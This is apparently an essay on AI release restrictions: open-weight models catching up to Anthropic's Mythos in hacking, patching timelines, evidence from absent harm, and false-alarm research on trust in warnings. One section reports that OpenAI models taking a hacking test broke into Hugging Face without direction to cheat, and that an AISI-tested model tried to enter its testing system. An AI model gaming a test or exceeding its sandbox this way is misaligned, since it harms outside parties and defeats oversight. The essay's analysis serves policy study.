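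Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level on AISI's new simulated networks, which have stronger security than the old ones. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

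These samples are small. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed two or fewer times in about one in six sets of ten attempts, so Mythos 5 may be better than its score. The networks also had no active defenders. But Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, so an open model that performs comparably to Mythos 5 has very probably caught up with Mythos Preview in this kind of attack. The evidence on building exploits is less complete. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his own earlier statement that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures", but GLM-5.3's exploit score was well below that of Mythos 5.

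Open models may be even closer in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. In hacking, Moonshot published weights of similar ability to Mythos 5 about five months after that model's release in June. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July. Closed models have also improved, and two newer OpenAI models have completed the network that neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the current best closed models in 2027.

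### Which limit came first

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked | 9 June | 63 |
| Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights | 14 August | 129 |
| Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 208 to 237 |

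With a lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April, an equal open-weight model would have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 59 days before that period began. For most customers, the restriction therefore ended because of the company's own decision, not because of open models.

Fable 5 blocked the abilities attackers wanted unless they found a jailbreak, so the important date for them was probably the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, 4.7 months after the announcement. If GLM-5.3 was not good enough at building exploits, the relevant model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the date is about seven to eight months after the announcement. In either case, open weights made these abilities available without effective safeguards while Anthropic was still limiting them to vetted users.

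Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. One company's release does not refute a forecast about many companies, but a defender who relied on having at least six months would have had less time than planned.

Attackers could also use weaker models before one equal to the restricted model became available. Uren wrote in June that open models were already speeding up skilled hackers' work, though they could not run a whole campaign by themselves. Attacks before late August needed more human skill than later ones, but some attackers had that skill.

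### How much of the time defenders could use

The first partners had about 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights were public. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic invited on 2 June had at most 87, and they first had to meet its security requirements. Commey's model of a head start gives a rough idea of what this difference means. If defenders repair flaws at an average rate of μ per year and attackers get an equal model after T years, the share of repairs finished in time is

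1 − e^(−μT).

With 143 days, organisations that take an average of three months per repair finish 79% of their repairs, and those that take a year finish 32%. With 87 days, the shares are 61% and 21%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that every organisation has a list of its flaws on the first day.

The time was also short compared with Anthropic's own disclosure schedule. Anthropic waits 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing its details, so for a flaw reported on 7 April the wait ended on 20 August. A maintainer who took the full 135 days to fix a flaw reported after about 15 April would have finished after GLM-5.3 was released.

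### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, so a low figure is unsurprising. Anthropic did not say in its June update how many flaws its partners had fixed in their own software.

Companies with paid security staff and control over their own code seem to have used the time well. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and Mosk found that firms with access to Mythos Preview fixed flaws as quickly as usual while disclosing far more of them. Open-source maintainers, who often lack both staff and money, fixed far fewer of the flaws Anthropic found for them.

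Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. A company can search more code by paying for more computing, but most of the later steps need people. Someone has to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and a maintainer has to understand it and write a fix that doesn't break anything else.

Anthropic promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Anthropic also offered trusted security teams the search tools it had built for the project, and it was discussing with other organisations how to review and repair open-source flaws on a larger scale. These measures address the right problem, but Anthropic announced them two months into the roughly five that passed before GLM-5.3's release.

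Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in the source code before users receive it in an update. In the meantime, attackers can use the change to locate the flaw and work out how to exploit it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read a user's files and steal saved passwords if the user just opened a web page. The researchers compromised six recent Firefox releases this way.

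An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, as Lambert notes. But the experiment shows that finding flaws creates a new danger if updates are slow, because every published fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Mozilla can shorten the delay by shipping updates sooner, and most copies of Firefox install them automatically. Operators of industrial equipment have a harder task because many must schedule each update around the machines they run, and few install patches even once a month.

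## Did the feared harms occur, and what does their absence show?

People eventually misused language models in most of the ways OpenAI feared in 2019, but with much stronger models than GPT-2 and often with little success. Open image models led to serious harm in little more than a year. Attacks that use AI have become more common since April 2026, though most of them don't seem to need abilities as advanced as those of Claude Mythos Preview. Where a feared harm has not appeared, there may have been no danger, the restriction may have worked, or the harm may still come.

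### Text models after GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI listed four possible misuses of models like GPT-2: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It found no cases of these before it published the full model in November, though its monitoring could have missed well-hidden ones.

Influence campaigns are the harm closest to the fake news that people feared. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response, and the company found no sign that the campaigns had spread beyond one platform.

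Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that propagandists used AI for routine work such as drafting and translation, and that none gained a breakthrough ability. A pro-Russian campaign probably used cloned voices to impersonate real journalists. That fits the fear of impersonation raised about GPT-2 in 2019, although GPT-2 could only write text.

People also used language models for spam and fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including spam comments apparently from the Philippines, a probable scam from Cambodia and deceptive job schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously by a non-native speaker. Better writing probably helps scammers, but these examples do not show how many more victims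 lost money as a result.

The record on abusive posts is mixed. In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups that had asked ChatGPT for such posts. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, for one group, but it gave the other group batches of comments that harassed dissidents and spread antisemitic claims.

Reports like these cover only the accounts a company catches, and they miss groups that run open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally, and says it does not know why these two groups chose ChatGPT instead. The campaigns it caught may therefore be less skilful than the ones it missed.

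The later misuse supports OpenAI's general forecast about language models but does little to justify withholding GPT-2. Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019, yet the groups in OpenAI's recent reports used far stronger models. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) adds that alternatives to GPT-2 were already available when OpenAI released the full model. One was the Brown students' copy, which had been public for more than two months. OpenAI's restriction cannot explain why observers saw no misuse of that copy, although two months is a short time.

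### Open image models

Harm followed release much more clearly with image generators. The weights of Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022, and users could switch off its safety filter and train it further on pictures of a particular person. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported on a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal and concluded that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make the images offline, where nobody could detect them.

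Fake sexual images of adults are also a serious problem, as Kapoor and colleagues found for open models. Closed models can cause similar harm if their safeguards are weak. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot that xAI runs on its own servers, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI could restrict the feature afterwards, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion.

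Images like these hurt the victim even if only a few people see them. A propagandist has to reach and persuade many people, which remains difficult even when the text is easy to produce. This may be why the harm from open image models appeared much sooner than the harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2.

### Hacking since April 2026

Attackers were already using public AI models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Davison (2026) reports in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* that the company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. That misuse is the baseline for measuring any later increase.

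Companies and researchers published far more software flaws in 2026 than before, and attackers exploited a small share of them. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those months. The figure was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

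As in Mosk's study, the percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall just because defenders publish more flaws. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months, but their share fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

By mid-November, the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the share exploited at about 1.4% again. If that percentage covers the whole period, attackers had exploited roughly 1,400 flaws, and the number exploited per month had more than doubled since the first half of the year even though the percentage had stayed about the same.

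The evidence from the timing of exploitation is mixed. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. If attackers had widely used AI to find new flaws before defenders did, that share should have risen.

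Flaws that researchers found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than other flaws. Of 1,061 such flaws, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. They had exploited only one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's project. These figures exclude any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves. Garrity judged the effect of AI so far "real but modest" and warned that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw is published.

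Garrity's data end in June, two months before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database that runs to 17 November 2026, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. AI carried out at least part of the attack by itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The database counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from journalists and security companies paying closer attention after April.

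Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are using software that lets an AI model run much of an attack. They combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

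The timing fits the prediction that attacks would increase once strong open models appeared. But the NCSC says attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary security measures could prevent nearly all of these attacks. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from faster and cheaper versions of old attacks, which do not require a model as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview.

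There are some signs of more advanced attacks. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which suggested that a language model had written it. The criminals planned to attack many targets, and Google may have stopped them by alerting the maker. Google did not identify the model but doubted that it was Gemini. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one attack program was exploiting already patched flaws without human input.

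In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, caused widespread alarm. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready on 21 October. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation. The precautions may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on real websites than people feared.

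### The wider release of GPT-5.5

On 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as High but not Critical. The company used stricter classifiers to block risky requests and monitored accounts for repeated misuse. It warned that some users might find the classifiers annoying.

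Some sceptics saw the release of GPT-5.5 as a test of Anthropic's warning. According to Epoch AI, they thought it was about as capable as Anthropic's model and pointed out that no catastrophe had followed. Garrity's figures show no early surge either. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. But GPT-5.5 was public for only the last ten weeks of that half-year.

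The comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards. GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at building exploits than the version Anthropic gave its partners, and attackers had to get past OpenAI's classifiers to use its full hacking ability. Anthropic's partners were also repairing flaws by then, so the restriction on Mythos Preview may have made GPT-5.5 safer to release.

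The release of GPT-5.5 is better evidence about the alternative, which is to release a model publicly with strong safeguards. OpenAI gave the public a model almost as good as an early version of Mythos Preview, and there was no obvious wave of attacks in the next ten weeks. Anthropic might therefore have been able to release a version of its own model with safeguards before June, if those safeguards were ready. Epoch AI still expected a big increase in successful attacks if the full abilities of Mythos models became widely available, unless patching became much faster.

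### The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its own models had hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The models were taking a hacking test and, without human direction, broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems.

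Limits on release could not have prevented this, because the models were running inside OpenAI. One had never been released, and Epoch AI's discussion indicates that the safeguards were off. OpenAI needed to isolate the test better from the outside world and to have monitoring that could stop the models in time. AISI had seen a smaller warning sign when it mistakenly gave a model an impossible task. The model tried to get into the testing system, which set off a security alert.

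Early access to a strong model might have helped Hugging Face find the flaws in its systems first. But it would not have been a sure defence, since OpenAI had the models all along and its systems had flaws too.

The incident shows that models of this class can break into real systems, which simulated networks without defenders could not show, but not how often criminals would succeed with the same models. Epoch AI expected that the strongest models had so far mostly helped defenders, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to them. It based this on the many flaws that companies were disclosing and fixing. This judgement is reasonable, but nobody observed what attackers would have done without the restrictions.

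### What can be inferred from the absence of harm

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and a 70% chance that it is harmless. Suppose also that a dangerous model has an 80% chance of causing no harm during the period in question if the developer restricts it, but only a 20% chance if the developer releases it without restriction. The table shows the expected outcomes in 100 such cases.

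| | Restricted | Released without restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless model, no harm | 70 | 70 |
| Dangerous model, no harm | 24 | 6 |
| Dangerous model, harm | 6 | 24 |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, given no harm | 24 ÷ 94 = 26% | 6 ÷ 76 = 8% |

The absence of harm lowers the estimate from 30% to about 26% under restriction, and to about 8% without it. In general, if p is the initial probability of danger and q is the chance that a dangerous model causes no harm in the period, the new probability is

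pq / (pq + 1 − p).

The better a restriction works, the weaker the absence of harm is as evidence that the model was safe. Restricting a model therefore protects people from a possible danger but makes it harder to find out whether the danger was real.

With the same numbers, the restriction prevents harm in 18 of the 100 cases, the difference between 24 and 6. Since 94 of the restricted cases pass without harm, a developer that credits its restriction would be right in 18 of those 94, or about 19% of the time. A sceptic who says the model was never dangerous would be right about 74% of the time, but the sceptic started with a 70% chance of being right, so the absence of harm adds very little to the argument.

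Much of the disagreement between supporters and sceptics is about how likely a dangerous model is to cause harm despite restrictions. Someone who thinks attackers can easily get a similar model elsewhere will consider such harm likely, and will therefore treat its absence as stronger evidence that the model was not dangerous. This reasoning applies to GPT-2, which two students copied within six months. Attackers had fewer substitutes for Mythos Preview before late August 2026, so the absence of harm before then is weaker evidence against Anthropic's warning.

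Harm can also take time to appear. Suppose that a dangerous model, released without restrictions, would cause harm at a constant rate, with the first harm coming after two years on average. Such a model would have a 78% chance of causing no harm in the first six months, so six months without harm would lower an estimated 30% chance that a model is dangerous only to 25%. Two years without harm would lower it to 14%.

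Missed harm has a similar effect. If a dangerous model would cause harm 80% of the time but investigators would notice only half of those cases, they would see no harm 60% of the time. The estimated chance that the model is dangerous would then fall to 20% instead of 8%. Poor monitoring can therefore make a release look safe, but it also makes the absence of observed harm weaker evidence against a warning.

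### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The most useful comparison is between similar models released at about the same time under different terms. If people misuse an open model much more than an equally capable closed one, the closed model's restrictions are probably preventing harm. If enough time has passed and people have misused neither, the closed model is probably less dangerous than its developer thought.

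GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro make this comparison possible for hacking, because Anthropic still gives only vetted users the full abilities of its comparable models. But investigators often don't know which model an attacker used, and *AI Hacking Incidents* names one in only 119 of its 289 cases. Misuse of closed models is also more likely to be traced, so a raw count of incidents could make those models look more dangerous than they are.

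Researchers could also compare different kinds of attack before and after the release of strong open-weight models. If restrictions had been holding back advanced exploits, those attacks should increase more than attacks on weak passwords and old flaws. In its account of the autumn increase, the NCSC mainly describes familiar attacks. This suggests that cheap automation tools contributed more to the increase than new abilities did, though attackers may not yet have learned to use the newer models well.

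A third comparison would test whether defenders benefited from their head start. Researchers could track break-ins to software that Anthropic's partners checked with Mythos Preview and to similar software that nobody checked with it. If attackers using strong open models broke into the unchecked software more often, this would suggest that the danger was real and that early access helped. The researchers would have to account for the partners' larger security budgets, which might have protected their software anyway.

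None of these comparisons can rule out future harm. That would require a developer to say in advance which harm it expects and roughly when. Anthropic's June forecast about rival models gave a date for the capability but no date by which attacks should follow.

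## Do unfulfilled warnings cost credibility?

A few months without incident are weak evidence that a restricted model was harmless, but they may still make people less likely to believe the company's next warning. The restriction would then make it harder for the company to convince people of a real danger later. Researchers have studied the same problem in weather forecasting, with conflicting results.

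### Lying, being wrong and being unlucky

*Revisiting the Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Trainor, Nagele and Scott, 2014) notes that the boy in Aesop's fable is lying, although people now apply the story to honest tornado warnings. People use the phrase just as loosely about AI. A developer accused of crying wolf may have lied, or it may have sincerely believed in a danger that the evidence did not support. It may also have given a reasonable warning of a harm that did not follow, either because the harm was never certain or because somebody prevented it.

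A lie is a reason to doubt what the same person says next, and an honest mistake is a reason to check their judgement more carefully. A reasonable warning that goes unfulfilled is hardly a reason for either, because if a forecaster correctly gives a flood a 20% chance, there will be no flood four times out of five.

Successful prevention is especially easy to mistake for a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed when the date changed. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the warnings had been foolish.

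Nothing suggests that OpenAI lied about GPT-2 in 2019. It may have overestimated the danger, or taken a sensible precaution against a risk it openly called uncertain. Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits has held up in tests. It is still unclear whether the company overestimated the harm that would follow.

### How many false alarms a real danger justifies

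Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that a good lookout should raise many false alarms. If losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times worse than running up the hill for nothing, stopping one wolf is worth up to 99 wasted runs. Grace thinks people who see real risks from AI are afraid to raise even one false alarm. She also thinks they make things worse if, when asked, they give the tempting answer that no AI safety researcher cried wolf about an earlier model, because doing so means accepting that a single false alarm would be shameful.

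The arithmetic is the standard rule for deciding whether to pay for protection. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, state it as paying whenever the probability of the loss is greater than the cost divided by the loss. The rule leaves out the neighbours, who may stay at home next time. With lost trust included, a developer should restrict a model if

pL > C + (1 − p)K,

where p is the chance of harm without the restriction, L is the loss if it happens, C is the cost of restricting, and K is the value of the trust lost through a false alarm. Solving for p gives a threshold of (C + K) / (L + K). The table shows the result for L = 100 and C = 1.

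| Trust lost through a false alarm (K) | Restrict if the chance of harm is above | False alarms per real danger at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 |
| 1 | 2% | About 50 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 16 or 17 |
| 20 | 17.5% | About 5 |

Even a fairly small loss of trust therefore rules out most of the false alarms that Grace's calculation allows, though many would still be acceptable. K is 5, for example, if another danger of the same size is certain to come and, after one false alarm, the next warning prevents 5% less of the harm. If that later danger is only 20% likely, K is 1.

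The formula assumes that a restriction always prevents the harm. If restrictions work only half the time, the threshold for K = 5 rises from 5.7% to about 11%. The formula also assumes that people can recognise a prevented attack. If they instead count every warning that isn't followed by an attack as a false alarm, the developer loses trust even when it was right, and the threshold rises from 5.7% to 6%.

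The people who respond to a warning may have different stakes from the person who gives it. A shepherd who could lose everything may want help at a 1% chance of a wolf. A neighbour who values the flock at only ten times the trouble of running should ignore any warning with less than a 10% chance of being true. Similarly, a software company that has to pull engineers off other work may need a higher probability that the warning is true before it acts than the AI developer needed to issue it.

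Grace recognises that nobody should get unlimited credit for warnings that never come true, and proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. Scoring takes a long time when the stated probabilities are low. Someone who correctly gives 20 separate dangers a 5% chance each will see none of them cause harm 36% of the time, so one or two unfulfilled warnings prove very little. Scoring also requires stated probabilities. OpenAI gave none for the misuse of GPT-2, and Anthropic wrote in April only that the consequences of models like Mythos Preview "could be severe".

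### What tornado warnings show

Tornado warnings are a good case for studying whether false alarms reduce trust, because American forecasters issue them often and about three-quarters are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the area and period it covers.

The most worrying evidence comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. But casualty figures do not show whether the victims had heard the warning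 and ignored it.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within a few weeks of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had actually done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to do anything to protect themselves, and in particular to take shelter. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower where the share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher.

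People's impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict what they did. Nearly two-thirds thought their area had few or none, although in most of the areas more than half the warnings were false. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate how often false alarms happen. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

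The same survey supports the distinction between a reasonable warning and a careless or dishonest one. When asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a justified warning of an event that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them said forecasters lied. Respondents who trusted their local forecasters more also thought false alarms were rarer.

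*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. It surveyed 4,162 people online in the south-eastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, while the true average for their counties was about 87%. The true share did not predict whether respondents had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

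After a false alarm, these respondents mostly felt relieved and grateful. About 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior. The survey may also have missed an effect of the actual share of false alarms, because that share was so high nearly everywhere. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false.

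The evidence is therefore mixed on whether frequent false alarms make people less likely to act. Even the surveys that differ most on this found that people greatly underestimate how many warnings are false, which suggests that they do not keep careful count of forecasters' false alarms.

Failing to warn can also reduce trust. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, which found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service. A developer that keeps quiet to protect its reputation could lose it if the harm happens. If silence about a real danger lowers trust by 20 units, the threshold in the example with K = 5 falls from 5.7% to 4.8%.

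The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. His earlier study with Sutter gives less support for this change, because it found that false alarms and notice time affected casualties about equally.

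False alarms have clearly reduced trust in some places. The magazine Nautilus reports that the emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, has gone off falsely many times. One resident said that if it sounded again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, though she knew that waiting was probably wrong. People under a tornado warning can often see the storm that worried the forecasters, but people who hear a siren go off by mistake have no good reason for the alarm. This fits the research summary in Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), which concludes that false alarms generally do not weaken the response to warnings as long as people understand the basis for them.

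### Stating a probability

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting paid off on average whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

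Most players also received advice from a computer, which recommended salt once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the player. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), an earlier account of the experiment, gives detailed results for 354 students. As the threshold rose from 10% to 40%, the share of false alarms fell from 68% to 53% and average trust rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale.

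Unlike trust, compliance with the advice was highest under the 20% and 30% rules and lower at either extreme. The strictest rule gave few false alarms but missed many freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. Telling players the chance of freezing along with the advice improved both their decisions and their compliance.

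Bolton and Katok found a similar benefit in a simpler game, in which players could pay to avoid a possible loss. Some players saw only a recommendation that was best on average, and others saw the probability of the loss. When protection was expensive and worth buying, players bought it 62% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and 88% of the time when they saw the probability. False alarms made both groups less likely to act on later warnings, but the effect was larger for players who saw only recommendations. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated did not make up for leaving out the probability.

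These results suggest that a developer would lose less trust by saying "we think there is a 10% chance of a serious attack" than by saying that a model is dangerous. But the players in both experiments read the probability themselves, whereas a developer's statement of uncertainty protects its reputation only if journalists and readers pass that uncertainty on. OpenAI expressed its uncertainty about GPT-2 clearly enough in 2019, but most people remember a model that was "too dangerous to release".

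### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI developers have announced only a handful of restrictions on safety grounds, so each warning makes up a large part of a developer's record. Weather forecasters issue so many warnings that one more false alarm barely changes their record. A single false alarm could therefore damage an AI developer's credibility more than a forecaster's.

A developer also has products to sell, so its audience may suspect a commercial motive that people would be unlikely to suspect in a public weather service. But the main audience for the Mythos warning was software companies and governments. Some of them could test the model or inspect the flaws it had found, so they had less need to rely on Anthropic's reputation than a family deciding whether to take shelter has to rely on a forecaster's.

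The biggest problem with comparing AI restrictions to tornado warnings is that a restriction is meant to change the outcome, whereas taking shelter does not stop a tornado. Forecasters can check afterwards whether a tornado came, regardless of how people responded to the warning. When no harm follows an AI restriction, observers may never agree on whether the warning was a false alarm or the restriction worked. It is therefore impossible to calculate a false alarm ratio for AI developers as the Weather Service does for its warnings, and each side can easily keep its own count of false alarms.

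### GPT-2 as an argument against Mythos

Critics quickly brought up GPT-2 when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. About a week after the announcement, *Mythical monster* (2026), an article in The Economist, recalled that Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's research director in 2019 and had said that the world needed time to prepare. The article noted that developers had since built far more powerful models "without unleashing Armageddon", but acknowledged that Amodei might be right this time.

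In 2019, OpenAI warned of misuse such as fake news and spam. Critics who judge that warning as if it had predicted the end of the world make it look much more mistaken than it was. The trust a developer loses therefore depends partly on what people think it said.

The argument returned when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Marcus asked whether anyone remembered 2019. In *GPT-2* (AbuAssar, 2026), a Hacker News discussion that began the same day, one user thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine-written text would do, and called the claim that Mythos was dangerous a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would believe was genuine, and somebody replied that it was almost impossible. Ingram writes in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that sceptics see the company as the boy who cried wolf and think it is also trying to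 sell shares.

The Decoder drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same precedent. It pointed out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, had published concrete findings. It also quoted the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought in 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 was not very useful because others could easily copy the model, but that it might set a useful precedent. For several years few developers followed it, and most tested their models, added safeguards and then released them.

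Disappointment with the GPT-2 warning may have contributed to developers' choice to keep models on their own servers, but they had other good reasons for it. Hosting a model let them earn money from it while keeping some control over its use.

Some important institutions acted on the Mythos warning despite memories of GPT-2. The bank JPMorganChase joined Project Glasswing at its launch. Britain's AISI tested the model within weeks, American agencies began testing it too, and the president's order of 2 June set up federal screening of new frontier models. This is modest evidence that institutions still took the warning seriously. But JPMorganChase got free use of a powerful tool, so it had little to lose by joining, and one bank does not show how banks in general reacted. The agencies could also have thought the model was worth testing without believing Anthropic.

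The critics and these institutions may differ largely in what they can check. A government laboratory can test a developer's claim itself, while a newspaper reader has to rely mostly on the developer's record. If so, GPT-2 damaged trust most among people who could not check the new claim. But these comments and decisions are anecdotes, and they do not measure how much the 2019 warning reduced trust. Someone who mentions GPT-2 may have distrusted AI companies anyway.

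An experiment like LeClerc and Joslyn's could separate the two. Researchers could remind a random half of a group of software engineers about GPT-2, show everyone the same new warning, and compare how much work each half would do to prepare. They could also vary whether the warning included a probability or independent test results. Asking people only whether they trust AI companies would be less informative, because players' trust in the road-salting game poorly predicted what they did.

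### Who loses the trust

In 2026, critics used OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 against Anthropic. They had some grounds, since Amodei and other people behind the 2019 decision had moved there. Newport's advice to discount AI companies' unverified claims is broader, and a company that has never exaggerated would lose as much credibility under it as one that has.

People who do not speak for a company can lose credibility too. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, gave a personal estimate of at least 10% for human extinction within a decade. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay published by the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismissed both by citing the technology industry's long history of failed predictions. Jones's examples include warnings that AI would take people's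 jobs, but also optimistic predictions, such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years.

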